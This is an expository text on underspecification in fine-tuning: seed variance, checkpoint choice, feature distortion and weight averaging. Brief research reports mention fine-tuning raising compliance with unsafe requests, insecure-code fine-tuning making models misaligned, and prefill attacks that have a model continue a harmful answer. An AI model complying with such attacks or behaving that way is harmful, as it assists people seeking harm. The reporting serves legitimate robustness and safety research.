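Many developers expect the spread between runs fine-tuned from one checkpoint to be small, because those runs start with nearly all their weights in common, whereas runs that start from random weights must each find their own features. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) found that image models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint end in the same loss basin, a region of weight settings where the loss stays low along the path between solutions. But such runs differ only in their fine-tuning seed,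 and the pretraining seed is a second source of variation.

### Two parts of the variance

Let $A$ be a fine-tuned model's accuracy on a stress test and $S$ the pretraining seed. The law of total variance splits the variance of $A$ into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(A) = E_S[\mathrm{Var}(A \mid S)] + \mathrm{Var}_S(E[A \mid S])$$

The first term, $\sigma_w^2$, is the variance among models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint, averaged over checkpoints. The second, $\sigma_b^2$, is the variance between the average scores of different checkpoints. A researcher who works with one public checkpoint has a single value of $S$, so repeated fine-tuning can estimate only $\sigma_w^2$.

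Suppose half of all pretraining seeds lead to models that score 70% on the stress test and the other half to models that score 40%, and the fine-tuning seed adds a standard deviation of one point. The standard deviation over all runs is about 15 points, but a researcher who fine-tunes a single checkpoint with different seeds would measure a standard deviation of about one point and conclude that the pipeline is stable.

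Adding fine-tuning runs does not reduce the variance that comes from the choice of checkpoints. If a researcher fine-tunes each of $k$ checkpoints $n$ times, the average score has a variance of $\sigma_b^2/k + \sigma_w^2/(kn)$, and raising $n$ shrinks only the second term. In the illustration, the estimate of the pipeline's average has a standard error of 15 points with 100 fine-tuning runs of one checkpoint, compared with 4.8 points with ten checkpoints fine-tuned once each.

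Low variance can also reflect a shared failure, as with the passive premises that all 100 copies of BERT got wrong. McCoy and colleagues also found shared errors on MNLI itself. Of the 9,815 pairs in the matched held-out set, all 100 copies labelled 6,526 correctly and 526 incorrectly. If the copies made their errors independently, they would be unlikely to all get the same pair wrong. Some of the 526 arguably have the wrong label in the dataset. In others, the premise and hypothesis share most of their words, but the premise does not entail the hypothesis. McCoy and colleagues take these pairs as further evidence that all the copies had adopted the word-overlap rule.

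### Fine-tuning seeds

Any two of the 100 copies agreed on 93.1% of the MNLI labels. They performed similarly on five of the six HANS categories, but accuracy ranged from 5% to 55% on the sixth, which contains pairs where the hypothesis reuses words from the premise but does not follow from it. McCoy and colleagues attribute this variation to many local minima in the loss that attract a network equally, and suggest that stronger inductive biases would reduce it.

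Networks trained from scratch can vary even more. McCoy and colleagues cite an experiment in which 50 copies of a network all scored above 99% on held-out data for an artificial symbol-replacement task. On the other test where the copies varied most, their accuracy ranged from near 0% to over 90%. The tasks are too different to tell how much variation BERT's pretraining removed, but a good deal clearly remained.

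The 100 copies also complicate the finding that runs from one checkpoint share a loss basin, because they ended up in more than one. Juneja and colleagues (2022) checked which copies are connected by a path of low loss. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), grouping the copies this way gives essentially the same groups as sorting them by their accuracy on HANS's word-overlap pairs. The copies that used syntax lie in one basin, and those that relied on shared words lie in another.

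A larger pretrained model does not necessarily vary less between fine-tuning runs. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tunings each of BERT-base and BERT-large on MRPC, a small paraphrase dataset. The standard deviation of the test error was 0.80 points for BERT-base and 2.24 for BERT-large. Much of the variation in BERT-base comes from the small test set, since two equally good runs can score differently on a small sample if they get different examples wrong. With an estimate of that effect removed, the standard deviations were 0.21 and 2.08 points. The remaining variation in BERT-large is only partly underspecification, because its runs differ in their true held-out accuracy. Scores on one held-out sample help predict scores on another, so a developer can identify and discard many of the bad runs.

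Underspecification is harder to detect when accuracy barely changes between runs. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with five seeds on each of 13 language tasks and measured how often two runs gave the same answer. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy stayed close to 85%, yet two runs disagreed on about 5% of the questions. On WiC, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, average accuracy was 68.4% and two runs disagreed on 21% of the questions. Runs tended to agree more on tasks with more training data, but the correlation was only moderate (0.41).

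Newer models show similar effects on tests other than held-out accuracy. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two general instruction datasets, five times each. They sent each model 440 unsafe requests and recorded the share it fulfilled. Fine-tuning raised this share in every setting regardless of seed, but the size of the increase varied between seeds. In the most extreme case, Llama after four passes through the Dolly dataset fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. The models sampled their answers at random in that test, which accounts for some of the gap.

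*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026), a company preprint, reports a larger difference between runs. The researchers fine-tuned mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their weights for each token (here about 4 billion), to reason in Greek. They trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and the runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a Greek reasoning benchmark. On logic questions, the second run scored 35.6, while the others scored 56.2 and 54.0. The 7.7-point range in overall scores was larger than any effect of training data or recipe that the researchers had measured and, until then, interpreted. They calculated that confirming their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds per configuration, and confirming an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. These seed counts are rough because they depend on a standard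 deviation from only three runs.

All three runs, however, reasoned in Greek throughout. The training data determined the language of the reasoning regardless of seed, but constrained benchmark accuracy much less.

### Pretraining seeds

To measure both parts of the variance, researchers have to repeat the pretraining. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT-large, with 340 million weights, five times on Wikipedia and a corpus of books, changing only the seed. They fine-tuned each checkpoint 20 times on each of three tasks, which gives 100 models per task. (Researchers who study cognitive biases use a related design, cross-tuning, in which they swap instruction datasets between pretrained models.)

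Held-out scores hardly differed between runs. Accuracy ranged from 83.4% to 84.4% on MNLI and from 96.0% to 96.5% on pronoun resolution, where the model decides which noun a pronoun refers to. In the third task, the model's ratings of sentence similarity correlated with human ratings at 0.87 to 0.90.

The stress test for the similarity task measured reliance on gender stereotypes. For a profession such as doctor, D'Amour and colleagues computed

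$$\mathrm{sim}(\text{a woman is walking}, \text{a doctor is walking}) - \mathrm{sim}(\text{a man is walking}, \text{a doctor is walking})$$

and correlated this difference, across professions, with the share of women employed in each in the United States. A model that ignores gender should give differences near zero. Among the 100 models the correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. A similar test of pronoun resolution gave correlations from 0.26 to 0.51, nearly as wide a range as the 0.31 to 0.55 that earlier researchers had found across different types of model.

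An F statistic measures how much of this spread comes from pretraining. It is 20 times the variance of the five checkpoint averages, each taken over 20 runs, divided by the variance among runs from the same checkpoint. If the pretraining seed made no difference, $F$ would be close to 1. The share of the total variance between checkpoints is roughly $(F-1)/(F-1+20)$. The table lists this share and the rank correlation between each stress test and held-out performance.

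| Measure | Type | F | Share from the pretraining seed | Rank correlation with held-out score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, matched | held-out | 1.71 | 3% | |
| HANS | stress test | 4.95 | 16% | 0.07 |
| MNLI pairs, numerical reasoning | stress test | 12.02 | 36% | 0.18 |
| MNLI pairs, negation | stress test | 19.62 | 48% | 0.17 |
| MNLI pairs, spelling errors | stress test | 25.11 | 55% | 0.40 |
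| Sentence similarity | held-out | 5.66 | 19% | |
| Similarity, gender correlation | stress test | 9.66 | 30% | 0.21 |
| Pronoun resolution | held-out | 48.98 | 71% | |
| Pronouns, gender correlation | stress test | 7.91 | 26% | 0.08 |

On MNLI, the pretraining seed hardly affects held-out accuracy but accounts for between a sixth and more than half of the variance on these stress tests. For pronouns, the seed explains the largest share of variance in held-out accuracy, but that accuracy varies by only half a percentage point, so the systematic differences between checkpoints are too small for a user to notice. The share of variance therefore has to be read together with the size of the variation.

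Five checkpoints also give only a rough estimate. Even if the standard assumptions of an F-test held, which D'Amour and colleagues think unlikely, a 95% interval for the HANS share would run from about 3% to 67%. They report p-values only to give a sense of scale. (The captions of their tables describe the ratio upside down. Their text and the p-values match the standard definition, in which a large $F$ means that the checkpoints differ.)

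The rank correlations between held-out scores and stress test scores are mostly close to zero, so the run with the best held-out score would rarely be the best on a stress test. Scores on the different stress tests also tend to correlate weakly with one another, so picking a run for its good HANS score does little to protect against other failures.

Fine-tuning seeds could produce the same kind of gender difference as pretraining seeds. D'Amour and colleagues took 20 models fine-tuned from one checkpoint for the similarity task and found the direction in which their ratings differed most, which explained 22% of the variation. Models at one end of this direction followed stereotypes in treating "man" and "nurse", or "woman" and "mechanic", as contradictory, and models at the other end did not treat them that way.

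The checkpoints already differed before any fine-tuning. On StereoSet, a test of whether a language model prefers stereotypical ways to complete a text, the overall scores of the five checkpoints spanned 3.35 points. That is a wider range than the top six models on the public leaderboard covered, even though those models differed in size, architecture and training data. The checkpoints varied more in how often they chose the stereotype than in how well they told sensible completions from senseless ones, which is close to what models are trained to do in pretraining.

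Such comparisons take a lot of compute, and most researchers use whatever checkpoint a laboratory has released. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) therefore published 25 copies of BERT-base, each pretrained from a different seed for about four and a half days on 16 specialized chips. They fine-tuned every copy five times on eight tasks and compared the average scores with those of Google's original BERT. On most tasks, the original scored within the range of the 25 copies. It beat all of them on Quora question pairs and did worse on SQuAD, a question-answering dataset. Some of these differences may come from the original training setup, which they could not reproduce exactly, but the results show that a well-known checkpoint may not be typical.

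Sellam and colleagues also provide the Multi-Bootstrap, a method for drawing conclusions about a training procedure instead of one checkpoint. It resamples both the 25 checkpoints and the test examples with replacement, computes the average score on the resampled data, and repeats this many times. The spread of the averages estimates the combined uncertainty from the pretraining seeds and the finite test set. To test an intervention, such as a debiasing method, a researcher applies it to every checkpoint and compares each modified checkpoint with its original. In a case study of gender bias, Sellam and colleagues used this method to measure effects that a single checkpoint might not have revealed.

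The main evidence for stability comes from *PolyPythias* (2025), which adds 45 pretraining runs to Pythia, a family of open language models, for a total of ten seeds at each of five sizes. It compared performance on downstream tasks, internal representations and the development of the weights during training, and concluded that language modelling is largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. This is reassuring about benchmark scores but is weaker evidence against underspecification, because D'Amour and colleagues' five BERTs would also look stable if tested only on MNLI.

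### 278 checkpoints with similar losses

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, repeated pretraining far more times, which was feasible because they used small transformers in an artificial world. The world consists of 5,175 real cities whose coordinates the model never sees. The pretraining text contains seven kinds of geometric fact, including the distance between two cities, written as "dist(p_6400, p_8995)=728". A model must learn something like a map to predict this text well.

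The fine-tuning task is new to the model. Given four cities, the model must state the signed angle between the line joining the first two and the line joining the last two, to within 10 degrees. In each training example, the four cities are either all from the Americas or all from the rest of the world, and the stress test mixes the two groups. A model with one map covering both groups should handle the mixture, but a model with two separate maps can fit the training examples without being able to combine the maps.

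Yang and Park pretrained 278 models from different seeds and fine-tuned each one. The final pretraining losses fell within a 5% band, and median accuracy on held-out examples of the fine-tuning task was 89%. Accuracy on the mixed examples, however, ranged from 7% to 50%. Guessing gives 6%, and always choosing the most common angle gives 10%. Models that never saw the two groups related during pretraining reached at most 20%, so Yang and Park count only scores above 20.5% as generalization. Of the 278 models, 216 failed to generalize by this standard, and only 15 reached 30%.

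Pretraining loss did not predict which runs would score well. Of the 27 runs with the lowest loss, two scored at least 30%, about as many as would be expected among 27 runs chosen at random. Yang and Park also fine-tuned 266 of the runs from the point where each first reached the same loss, for half the usual time. Accuracy still ranged from 8% to 45%, and the runs ranked in largely the same order as when fine-tuned from their final checkpoints (a correlation of 0.84).

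To separate the variance due to pretraining from the variance due to fine-tuning, the researchers drew 43 pretraining seeds at random and fine-tuned each resulting checkpoint with ten seeds. The standard deviation was 3.6 points between checkpoints and 2.1 within them, so the pretraining seed accounted for 73.6% of the variance. Fine-tuning only one of these checkpoints would have shown about half of the total standard deviation of 4.2 points. A second sample of seven pretraining seeds gave 89.9%, but the researchers had picked those seven to span the whole range, which inflates the share. The random sample also shows that most checkpoints differ by much less than the headline range of 7% to 50%, which covers the extremes of 278 runs.

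Low variance across fine-tuning seeds can reflect consistent failure as well as consistent success. Of the seven checkpoints, the two worst stayed between 5% and 10% across 14 seeds, while two near the threshold ranged from about 14% to as much as 35%. The worst checkpoints were among the most consistent, so a developer who used one of them would have seen little variation between runs even though every run failed.

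Neither the initial weights nor the data order alone determined a run's score. Yang and Park took ten runs, paired each run's initial weights with the data orders of the other nine, and pretrained all 90 new combinations. A run's original score did not predict how well its initial weights did with other data orders, or how well its data order did with other initial weights. No one could therefore have chosen a good seed in advance by finding good initial weights.

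Three experiments indicate that the checkpoints differ in their internal representation, the pattern of numbers with which the network encodes each city. In the first, Yang and Park supplied the true coordinates directly to the network's inner layers throughout pretraining and fine-tuning, and average accuracy on the mixed examples rose from 17% to 90%. When they shuffled the coordinates between cities, accuracy stayed at 17%, so the improvement came from the geometry and not just from having a consistent label for each city.

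In the second, Yang and Park copied a representation from a good checkpoint to a bad one. They continued pretraining the bad checkpoint with an extra penalty on the squared distance between its fifth-layer activations and the good one's, and kept the penalty on during fine-tuning. Accuracy on the mixed examples rose from 10% to 28% for one bad checkpoint and from 7% to 27% for another. When they instead trained the bad checkpoints to match the good one's predictions, the predictions became more alike, but accuracy on the mixed examples stayed at 7%. Training a model to match another's predictions on pretraining text, like matching its loss, does not make it generalize the same way after fine-tuning.

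For the third, they pretrained models on text that never related a city in the Americas to one elsewhere. Fine-tuning did not make up for this gap in any of 30 runs from these models. In 25 further runs, adding text after pretraining that related the two groups did not help either. Copying the representation of a model with a joint map, however, raised one of these models from 8% to 32%.

Ordinary fine-tuning can also hide the difference. Most bad checkpoints fitted the angle task by reshaping their representation, so held-out accuracy was high whether or not a checkpoint generalized. Yang and Park removed some of the solutions available to the bad checkpoints by penalizing changes to the fifth layer during fine-tuning. As a result, held-out accuracy ranged from 10% to 86%, and its correlation with accuracy on the mixed examples rose from 0.51 to 0.67.

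The researchers then fine-tuned the ten public seeds of Pythia at 160 and 410 million weights on statements about 400 people, 60 cities and 20 countries, all invented. The statements gave the city each person lives in and the country each city is in. For 240 of the people, the training data also included the question of which country they live in. The stress test was the same question about the other 160. Accuracy on the stress test ranged from 21% to 32% across the seeds of the smaller model and from 30% to 54% across those of the larger, compared with 5% for chance.

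Copying a representation also helped here. The worst seed of the smaller model scored 22.2% after ordinary fine-tuning, 25.6% with a penalty that kept its activations near their original values, and 40.3% when the penalty pulled them towards a strong seed's activations. For the larger model, copying from layers 20 and 22 (of 24) beat the control, which used the model's own activations, in 22 of 24 comparisons. Copying from early layers gave no gain over the control.

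These Pythia results are weaker evidence about seeds than about copying. The ranges come from one fine-tuning run per checkpoint, so they mix the two parts of the variance. Each score is the highest that a run reached on the stress test at any point in fine-tuning, which favours unstable runs. Which seeds count as "strong" also depends on the fine-tuning method. At 410 million weights, one of the two seeds used as models for copying had the highest score of the ten with the penalty, but scored only 30% with ordinary fine-tuning, level with the worst.

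Yang and Park acknowledge that their main results are synthetic and that they don't know whether large language models behave the same way. They found no property of a representation that reliably predicts how well a checkpoint will fine-tune, and copying raised bad checkpoints to only about 28%, compared with 90% for true coordinates. The pretraining seed explains much more of the variance in their experiments than D'Amour and colleagues' estimates suggest for BERT on HANS, where most of the spread came from fine-tuning. Yang and Park's experiments do show that underspecification can move to the pretraining seed even when the corpus, architecture and task data are the same, with no visible sign in the loss.

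### Checkpoints from one pretraining run

Even checkpoints from a single pretraining run generalize differently. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-Training*, tested intermediate checkpoints of OLMo3 and Apertus, two open families of language models whose developers released the training data and saved weights. Many of their tests are prompts whose solved examples fit two rules. In one, the examples are simple arithmetic problems whose answers run 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the next question might be 68 − 60. A model answers 8 if it does the arithmetic, or the next number in the count if it continues the sequence.

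OLMo3-32B, the larger of the two OLMo3 models, scored 81% on this test after 2.17 trillion tokens of pretraining, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. The drop and recovery happened within about 40 billion tokens, less than 2% of the training up to that point. Similar swings appeared on other tests. In one that listed about 90 unremarkable facts about a historical figure, the model named him correctly about 90% of the time from 2 trillion tokens onwards, but its accuracy on follow-up questions about his life varied between 20% and 95% at neighbouring checkpoints.

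Wen and colleagues rule out several simple explanations for the swings. Accuracy on ten ordinary benchmarks was stable over the same checkpoints, so the models were not fluctuating in general. Measuring the probability of the right answer instead of counting correct answers did not remove the swings. The models had seen 9 to 90 times as much text as a well-known rule recommends for their size, so they were not undertrained. A further training step on random pretraining data barely changed the probabilities, even at a high learning rate. Averaging the weights of five consecutive checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them.

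The single-step test rules out jitter from one update to the next, but the swings developed over billions of tokens, so a slower effect of the optimization could still contribute. Wen and colleagues propose that circuits for general rules and for shallow patterns compete for a network's limited capacity, and that the text in each stretch of training affects which kind dominates. In a preliminary experiment, they continued pretraining one checkpoint on text chosen to favour one of the two behaviours, and its score on the sums test settled in the chosen direction. With randomly chosen text, the score kept swinging. This supports a role for the data, but the evidence comes from one test and one checkpoint.

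OLMo3-32B followed the intended rule more often than the version with 7 billion weights, which scored near 0% on one letter-counting test throughout pretraining. But the larger model's scores still swung between checkpoints on harder tasks, and they did not rise and fall together across tasks. Across checkpoints, the correlation between scores on two collections of film reviews with reversed labels was only 0.43, and between sentiment and topic tasks it was near zero, so a checkpoint can do well on one test and badly on another.

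The choice of checkpoint also affects what fine-tuning does. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned successive checkpoints on the same insecure code, which can make a model misbehave on unrelated questions. Some checkpoints became measurably more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the direction of the effect changed repeatedly across the sequence.

They then compared two checkpoints of OLMo3-32B, one at 4.5 trillion tokens that did well on their tests and one at 4.9 trillion that did poorly. After the same training on mathematics, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the later one scored 29.8%. After general instruction training that included some safety examples, the earlier checkpoint resisted 53% of attacks in which the attacker writes the opening words of a harmful answer for the model to continue, compared with 21% for the later one.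 The researchers picked these two for their contrast, which exaggerates the typical difference, but the earlier checkpoint also outperformed the final one and the others they sampled nearby. Developers normally release the final checkpoint, and neither the pretraining loss nor the ordinary benchmarks would have led them to choose an earlier one.

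## How fine-tuning can damage pretrained features

Fine-tuning a good checkpoint can undo what made it good. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, derived this effect in a small model and then looked for it in image classifiers. If they are right, a fine-tuned model's failure on a stress test doesn't prove that pretraining left the choice of predictor open, because fine-tuning may have unsettled a choice that pretraining had settled.

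### A pretrained feature layer with a new head

The model computes $f(x) = v^\top B x$. The feature layer $B$ is a matrix that maps an input of $d$ numbers to $k$ features, and the head $v$ is a list of $k$ weights that combine the features into a prediction. Pretraining supplies $B_0$, the starting value of $B$. The head is new, so it starts at zero or at random values. If the rows of $X$ are the training inputs and $Y$ holds the correct outputs, the training loss is $\|XB^\top v - Y\|^2$. Linear probing adjusts only $v$, while full fine-tuning adjusts both $v$ and $B$.

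The gradient of the loss with respect to the feature layer is

$$\nabla_B \hat{L} = 2\,v\,(XB^\top v - Y)^\top X$$

An input $u$ has the features $Bu$, and each training step changes them by a multiple of $v\,(XB^\top v - Y)^\top Xu$. If $u$ is orthogonal to every training input, then $Xu = 0$ and its features never change. The features of inputs in $S$, the span of the training inputs, change because a head with arbitrary weights makes large errors and training changes the feature layer to reduce them.

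The head changes at the same time as the feature layer. If the steps are very small, $vv^\top - BB^\top$ keeps its starting value throughout training, so the feature layer has to change along with the head. By the end of training, the head fits the altered features for inputs inside $S$. Inputs outside $S$ still produce the old features, which the head no longer fits.

The regression version of the earlier object and background example, where the score at (1, 1) must be 2.2, shows how large the effect can be. Suppose pretraining has produced exactly the right feature, the object, so that $B_0 = (1, 0)$. The intended predictor then needs only a head of 2.2, which linear probing finds. Full fine-tuning gives a different result for each starting head.

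| Starting head | Final head | Final feature layer | Score at (1, 1) | Score at (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 (from probing) | 2.20 | (1.00, 0.00) | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 0 | 1.15 | (1.46, 0.46) | 2.20 | 1.15 |
| −1 | −1.35 | (−0.31, −1.31) | 2.20 | −1.35 |
| −2.2 | −2.20 | (0.00, −1.00) | 2.20 | −2.20 |

All four models fit the training pictures exactly. The picture (1, −1) is orthogonal to them, so its feature stays at 1 and its score equals the final head. When the head starts at zero, training changes both the head and the feature layer to reach 2.2, so the head stops about halfway to the value that would be correct for the unchanged feature. When the head starts at −2.2, training reverses the sign of the feature on the training pictures instead of the sign of the head. The resulting model relies entirely on the background, although it started with a perfect feature for the object.

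### The conditions of the theorem

Kumar and colleagues prove a lower bound on the error that fine-tuning makes on shifted data:

$$\sqrt{L_{shifted}} \;\ge\; \sqrt{\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)}\left(\frac{\cos\theta}{\sqrt{k}}\cdot\frac{\min(\varphi,\ \varphi^2/\|w_*\|)}{(1+\|w_*\|)^2} - \epsilon\right)$$

Here $v_*$ and $B_*$ are the true head and features, and $w_* = B_*^\top v_*$. The pretrained features are at most a distance $\epsilon$ from the true ones. The mismatch between the starting head $v_0$ and the true head is $\varphi^2 = |(v_0^\top v_*)^2 - (v_*^\top v_*)^2|$. The largest principal angle between the directions that the pretrained features use and the directions orthogonal to $S$ is $\theta$. $\Sigma$ is the average of $xx^\top$ over the shifted inputs, and $\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is its smallest singular value.

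The theorem holds under these conditions:

- The training inputs span fewer than $d - k$ directions.
- The shifted inputs vary in every direction, so $\Sigma$ is invertible.
- Every direction that the pretrained features use lies at least partly outside $S$, so $\cos\theta > 0$.
- Training uses gradient descent with vanishingly small steps.

The bound is informative only when the pretrained features are good enough for the bracket to be positive. (The published text reverses a sign in the gradient and an inequality in one lemma, but neither slip affects the result. The two-number example is one dimension too small for the first condition, though the argument still works there.)

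In the proof, the features outside $S$ are still the pretrained ones, so the model can be right there only if the head comes close to $v_*$. A head that starts far from $v_*$ has to change a lot to get there, which forces the features inside $S$ to change a lot too, and the predictions inside $S$ then go wrong. With such a head, the model is wrong either inside or outside $S$ at every moment of training, so stopping early does not avoid the error.

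The theorem gives conditions under which fine-tuning must fail, but it does not guarantee success when those conditions don't hold. For example, because $\varphi$ depends on the square of $v_0^\top v_*$, it is zero for the starting head of −2.2, even though that head led to the worst model in the table.

Kumar and colleagues' result that linear probing does better on shifted data also requires the training inputs to span more than $k$ directions, so that the data can determine the head. As the pretrained features approach the true ones, the ratio of probing's error on shifted data to fine-tuning's goes to zero. On data from the training distribution, fine-tuning does better when the features are imperfect, since it can correct them. This suggests the compromise of training the head alone first and then fine-tuning everything. With perfect features, this procedure has no error on shifted data,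 but Kumar and colleagues could not prove a similar guarantee for imperfect features.

### Tests on ten distribution shifts

To test the theory, Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned image models that had learned from unlabelled pictures or from captions. They chose settings by accuracy on familiar data and used the shifted data only for scoring. In CIFAR-10 and STL, the task is to recognize ten kinds of object in small photographs, and CIFAR-10.1 is a close copy of the CIFAR-10 test set. For DomainNet, the team fine-tuned models on sketches and tested them on photographs, clip art and paintings. Living-17 and Entity-30 test models on new members of known categories, such as brown bears after training on black bears. FMoW uses satellite images from North America for training and from Africa and Europe for testing. The table gives accuracy in percent, with familiar data before the slash and shifted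 data after it.

| Training data and shift | Fine-tuning | Linear probing | Probing, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to STL | 97.3 / 82.4 | 91.8 / 85.1 | 97.5 / 90.7 |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 | 97.3 / 92.3 | 91.8 / 82.7 | 97.5 / 93.5 |
| DomainNet | 84.5 / 55.5 | 89.4 / 79.7 | 91.6 / 80.7 |
| Living-17 | 97.1 / 77.8 | 96.5 / 82.2 | 97.8 / 82.6 |
| Entity-30 | 93.6 / 60.7 | 90.6 / 63.2 | 93.7 / 62.3 |
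| FMoW | 56.5 / 32.0 | 49.1 / 36.6 | 51.8 / 36.8 |
| Average, with ImageNet and its four shifts | 85.1 / 59.3 | 82.9 / 66.2 | 85.7 / 68.9 |

Linear probing beat fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifts. The exceptions were CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2, which both closely imitate the original data. DomainNet and two of the ImageNet shifts account for most of the seven-point average gap. On the renditions in ImageNet-R, fine-tuning scored 52.4% and probing scored 70.6%. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that an earlier model had misclassified, fine-tuning scored 27.8% and probing scored 45.7%. Probing followed by fine-tuning had the best averages on both the original and the shifted data.

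As the theorem predicts, stopping fine-tuning early did not close the gap. Even when Kumar and colleagues used the shifted data to choose the stopping point and learning rate, fine-tuning averaged 61.3% and probing 67.1%. They also tested the theory's requirement of good features. With a checkpoint that was ten points worse on ImageNet, fine-tuning beat probing on the shifted Living-17 data by 71% to 66%.

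Direct measurements of the features support the theory less firmly. On Living-17, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of shifted images by 0.0167. Familiar images' features moved more, as predicted, but in the linear model the features of inputs outside the training span would not move at all. Linear probing before fine-tuning cut both distances to about 0.001. This is consistent with the claim that a good head protects the features, but it provides little evidence about whether uneven movement causes the errors.

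Other experiments show how much the result depends on the checkpoint. *EEG Foundation Models Need Channel Adaptation, but Fixed Channel Mappings Often Suffice* (2026) tested models pretrained on recordings of brain activity and found fine-tuning worse than a frozen probe in 28 of 109 conditions. Fine-tuning lowered EEGPT's accuracy in 19 of 24 conditions but raised CBraMod's in 19 of 25. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports the opposite of Kumar and colleagues' average result. Across six training domains, linear probing had the lowest accuracy on shifted images (61%), full fine-tuning had the highest (73%), and the other five strategies performed much alike.

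Probing first may also only postpone the damage. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) studies two-layer networks in which probing does not find the best head for the pretrained features, even with unlimited data. The head therefore still has to adjust once fine-tuning begins, and the features distort about as much as in ordinary fine-tuning. The paper's remedy is to give the inner layers a smaller learning rate than the head throughout training.

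### Robustness lost along the way

In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) measured effective robustness after every pass through the training data. Most of their models were image networks that Google had pretrained on up to 300 million pictures. During fine-tuning on ImageNet or CIFAR-10, effective robustness rose, peaked and then declined. It disappeared on ImageNet-V2, but some remained on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet, a set of household objects in varied scenes. Models trained from scratch had no significant effective robustness at any point.

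During fine-tuning, the pretrained models' accuracy on the shifted data kept rising, but their effective robustness fell, and they lost their advantage over models trained from scratch. Both kinds of model could reach the same held-out accuracy, but the pretrained models made unusual predictions partway through fine-tuning. The best of them correctly labelled 10% of the ImageNet images that every ordinary model got wrong.

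Andreassen and colleagues tried to preserve a pretrained network's effective robustness during fine-tuning by preventing it from forgetting ImageNet. Fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 alone reduced the network's ImageNet accuracy from 69% to 39%. Mixing ImageNet pictures into the fine-tuning data kept that accuracy at 63% but did not improve effective robustness. Effective robustness also declined when they trained only the last layer, which leaves the pretrained features unchanged.

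### Averaging with the zero-shot model

CLIP can classify images before any fine-tuning, by comparing each image with a caption for every class. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, used this starting point to recover lost robustness. They fine-tune CLIP as usual and then average its weights with the original ones:

$$\theta = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_{zero\text{-}shot} + \alpha\,\theta_{fine\text{-}tuned}$$

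"Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models" introduces WiSE-FT, which averages a model's original and fine-tuned weights. It recommends an equal average ($\alpha = 0.5$) when a developer knows nothing more about the task. Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks normally produces a useless network, but WiSE-FT works because accuracy stays high along the straight line between the original and fine-tuned weights. The table gives accuracy in percent for one large CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet.

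| Model | ImageNet | V2 | R | Sketch | ObjectNet | A | Average of the five shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6 | 70.5 | 89.0 | 60.9 | 69.1 | 77.7 | 73.4 |
| Final layer fine-tuned | 85.2 | 75.8 | 85.3 | 58.7 | 67.2 | 76.1 | 72.6 |
| All layers fine-tuned | 86.2 | 76.8 | 79.8 | 57.9 | 63.3 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Zero-shot and fully fine-tuned, averaged | 86.8 | 79.5 | 89.4 | 64.7 | 71.1 | 79.9 | 76.9 |

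Fine-tuning all layers raised accuracy on ImageNet by 9.6 points but lowered average accuracy on the shifted test sets by 4.8 points. The head in this experiment came from CLIP's own captions, so a randomly initialized head cannot be the only cause of lost robustness. Averaging weights produced a model that did better than the fully fine-tuned model on every test set.

The comparison also clearly demonstrates underspecification. Both models belong to the same function class, and the averaged one scores slightly higher on held-out data and 8.3 points higher on the shifted data. The fine-tuning objective therefore did not require the loss of robustness. Robustness also depended on settings that barely affected held-out accuracy. A tenfold change in learning rate changed ImageNet accuracy by 0.3 points and accuracy on shifted data by as much as 8 points.

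Averaging helps even where the zero-shot model is poor. On satellite images and wildlife photographs, that model scored below 30% under the shift, yet averaging improved on the fine-tuned model by 3.5 and 6.2 points. Recovering the abilities of such a weak model can't fully explain those gains. Wortsman and colleagues point to the fact that the two models make different mistakes. In the simpler case where fine-tuning changes only the final layer, the zero-shot model is more confident on shifted data and the fine-tuned model is more confident on ImageNet, so each tends to have more influence on the average where it is more accurate.

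### Language models and low-rank adapters

A classifier built on BERT gets a new random head, as in Kumar and colleagues' model. In *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, Tomihari and Sato (2024) extended the analysis to such networks with an approximation that treats training as a small, linear change around the starting weights. They reproduce the result that features outside the training span stay fixed in the linear case, and they find a second reason why probing first protects features. Probing makes the head's weights much larger, so smaller changes in the features are enough to change the output. The larger head also makes the model's stated probabilities less accurate, but a simple rescaling can correct this.

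Developers who fine-tune a large language model to write text usually keep its pretrained output layer, so there is no random head to distort the features. The CLIP results show that keeping this layer doesn't guarantee that the pretrained features are preserved. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) examined a Gemma model and found that its activations stayed highly aligned with the original ones after substantial fine-tuning, although some interpretable features changed.

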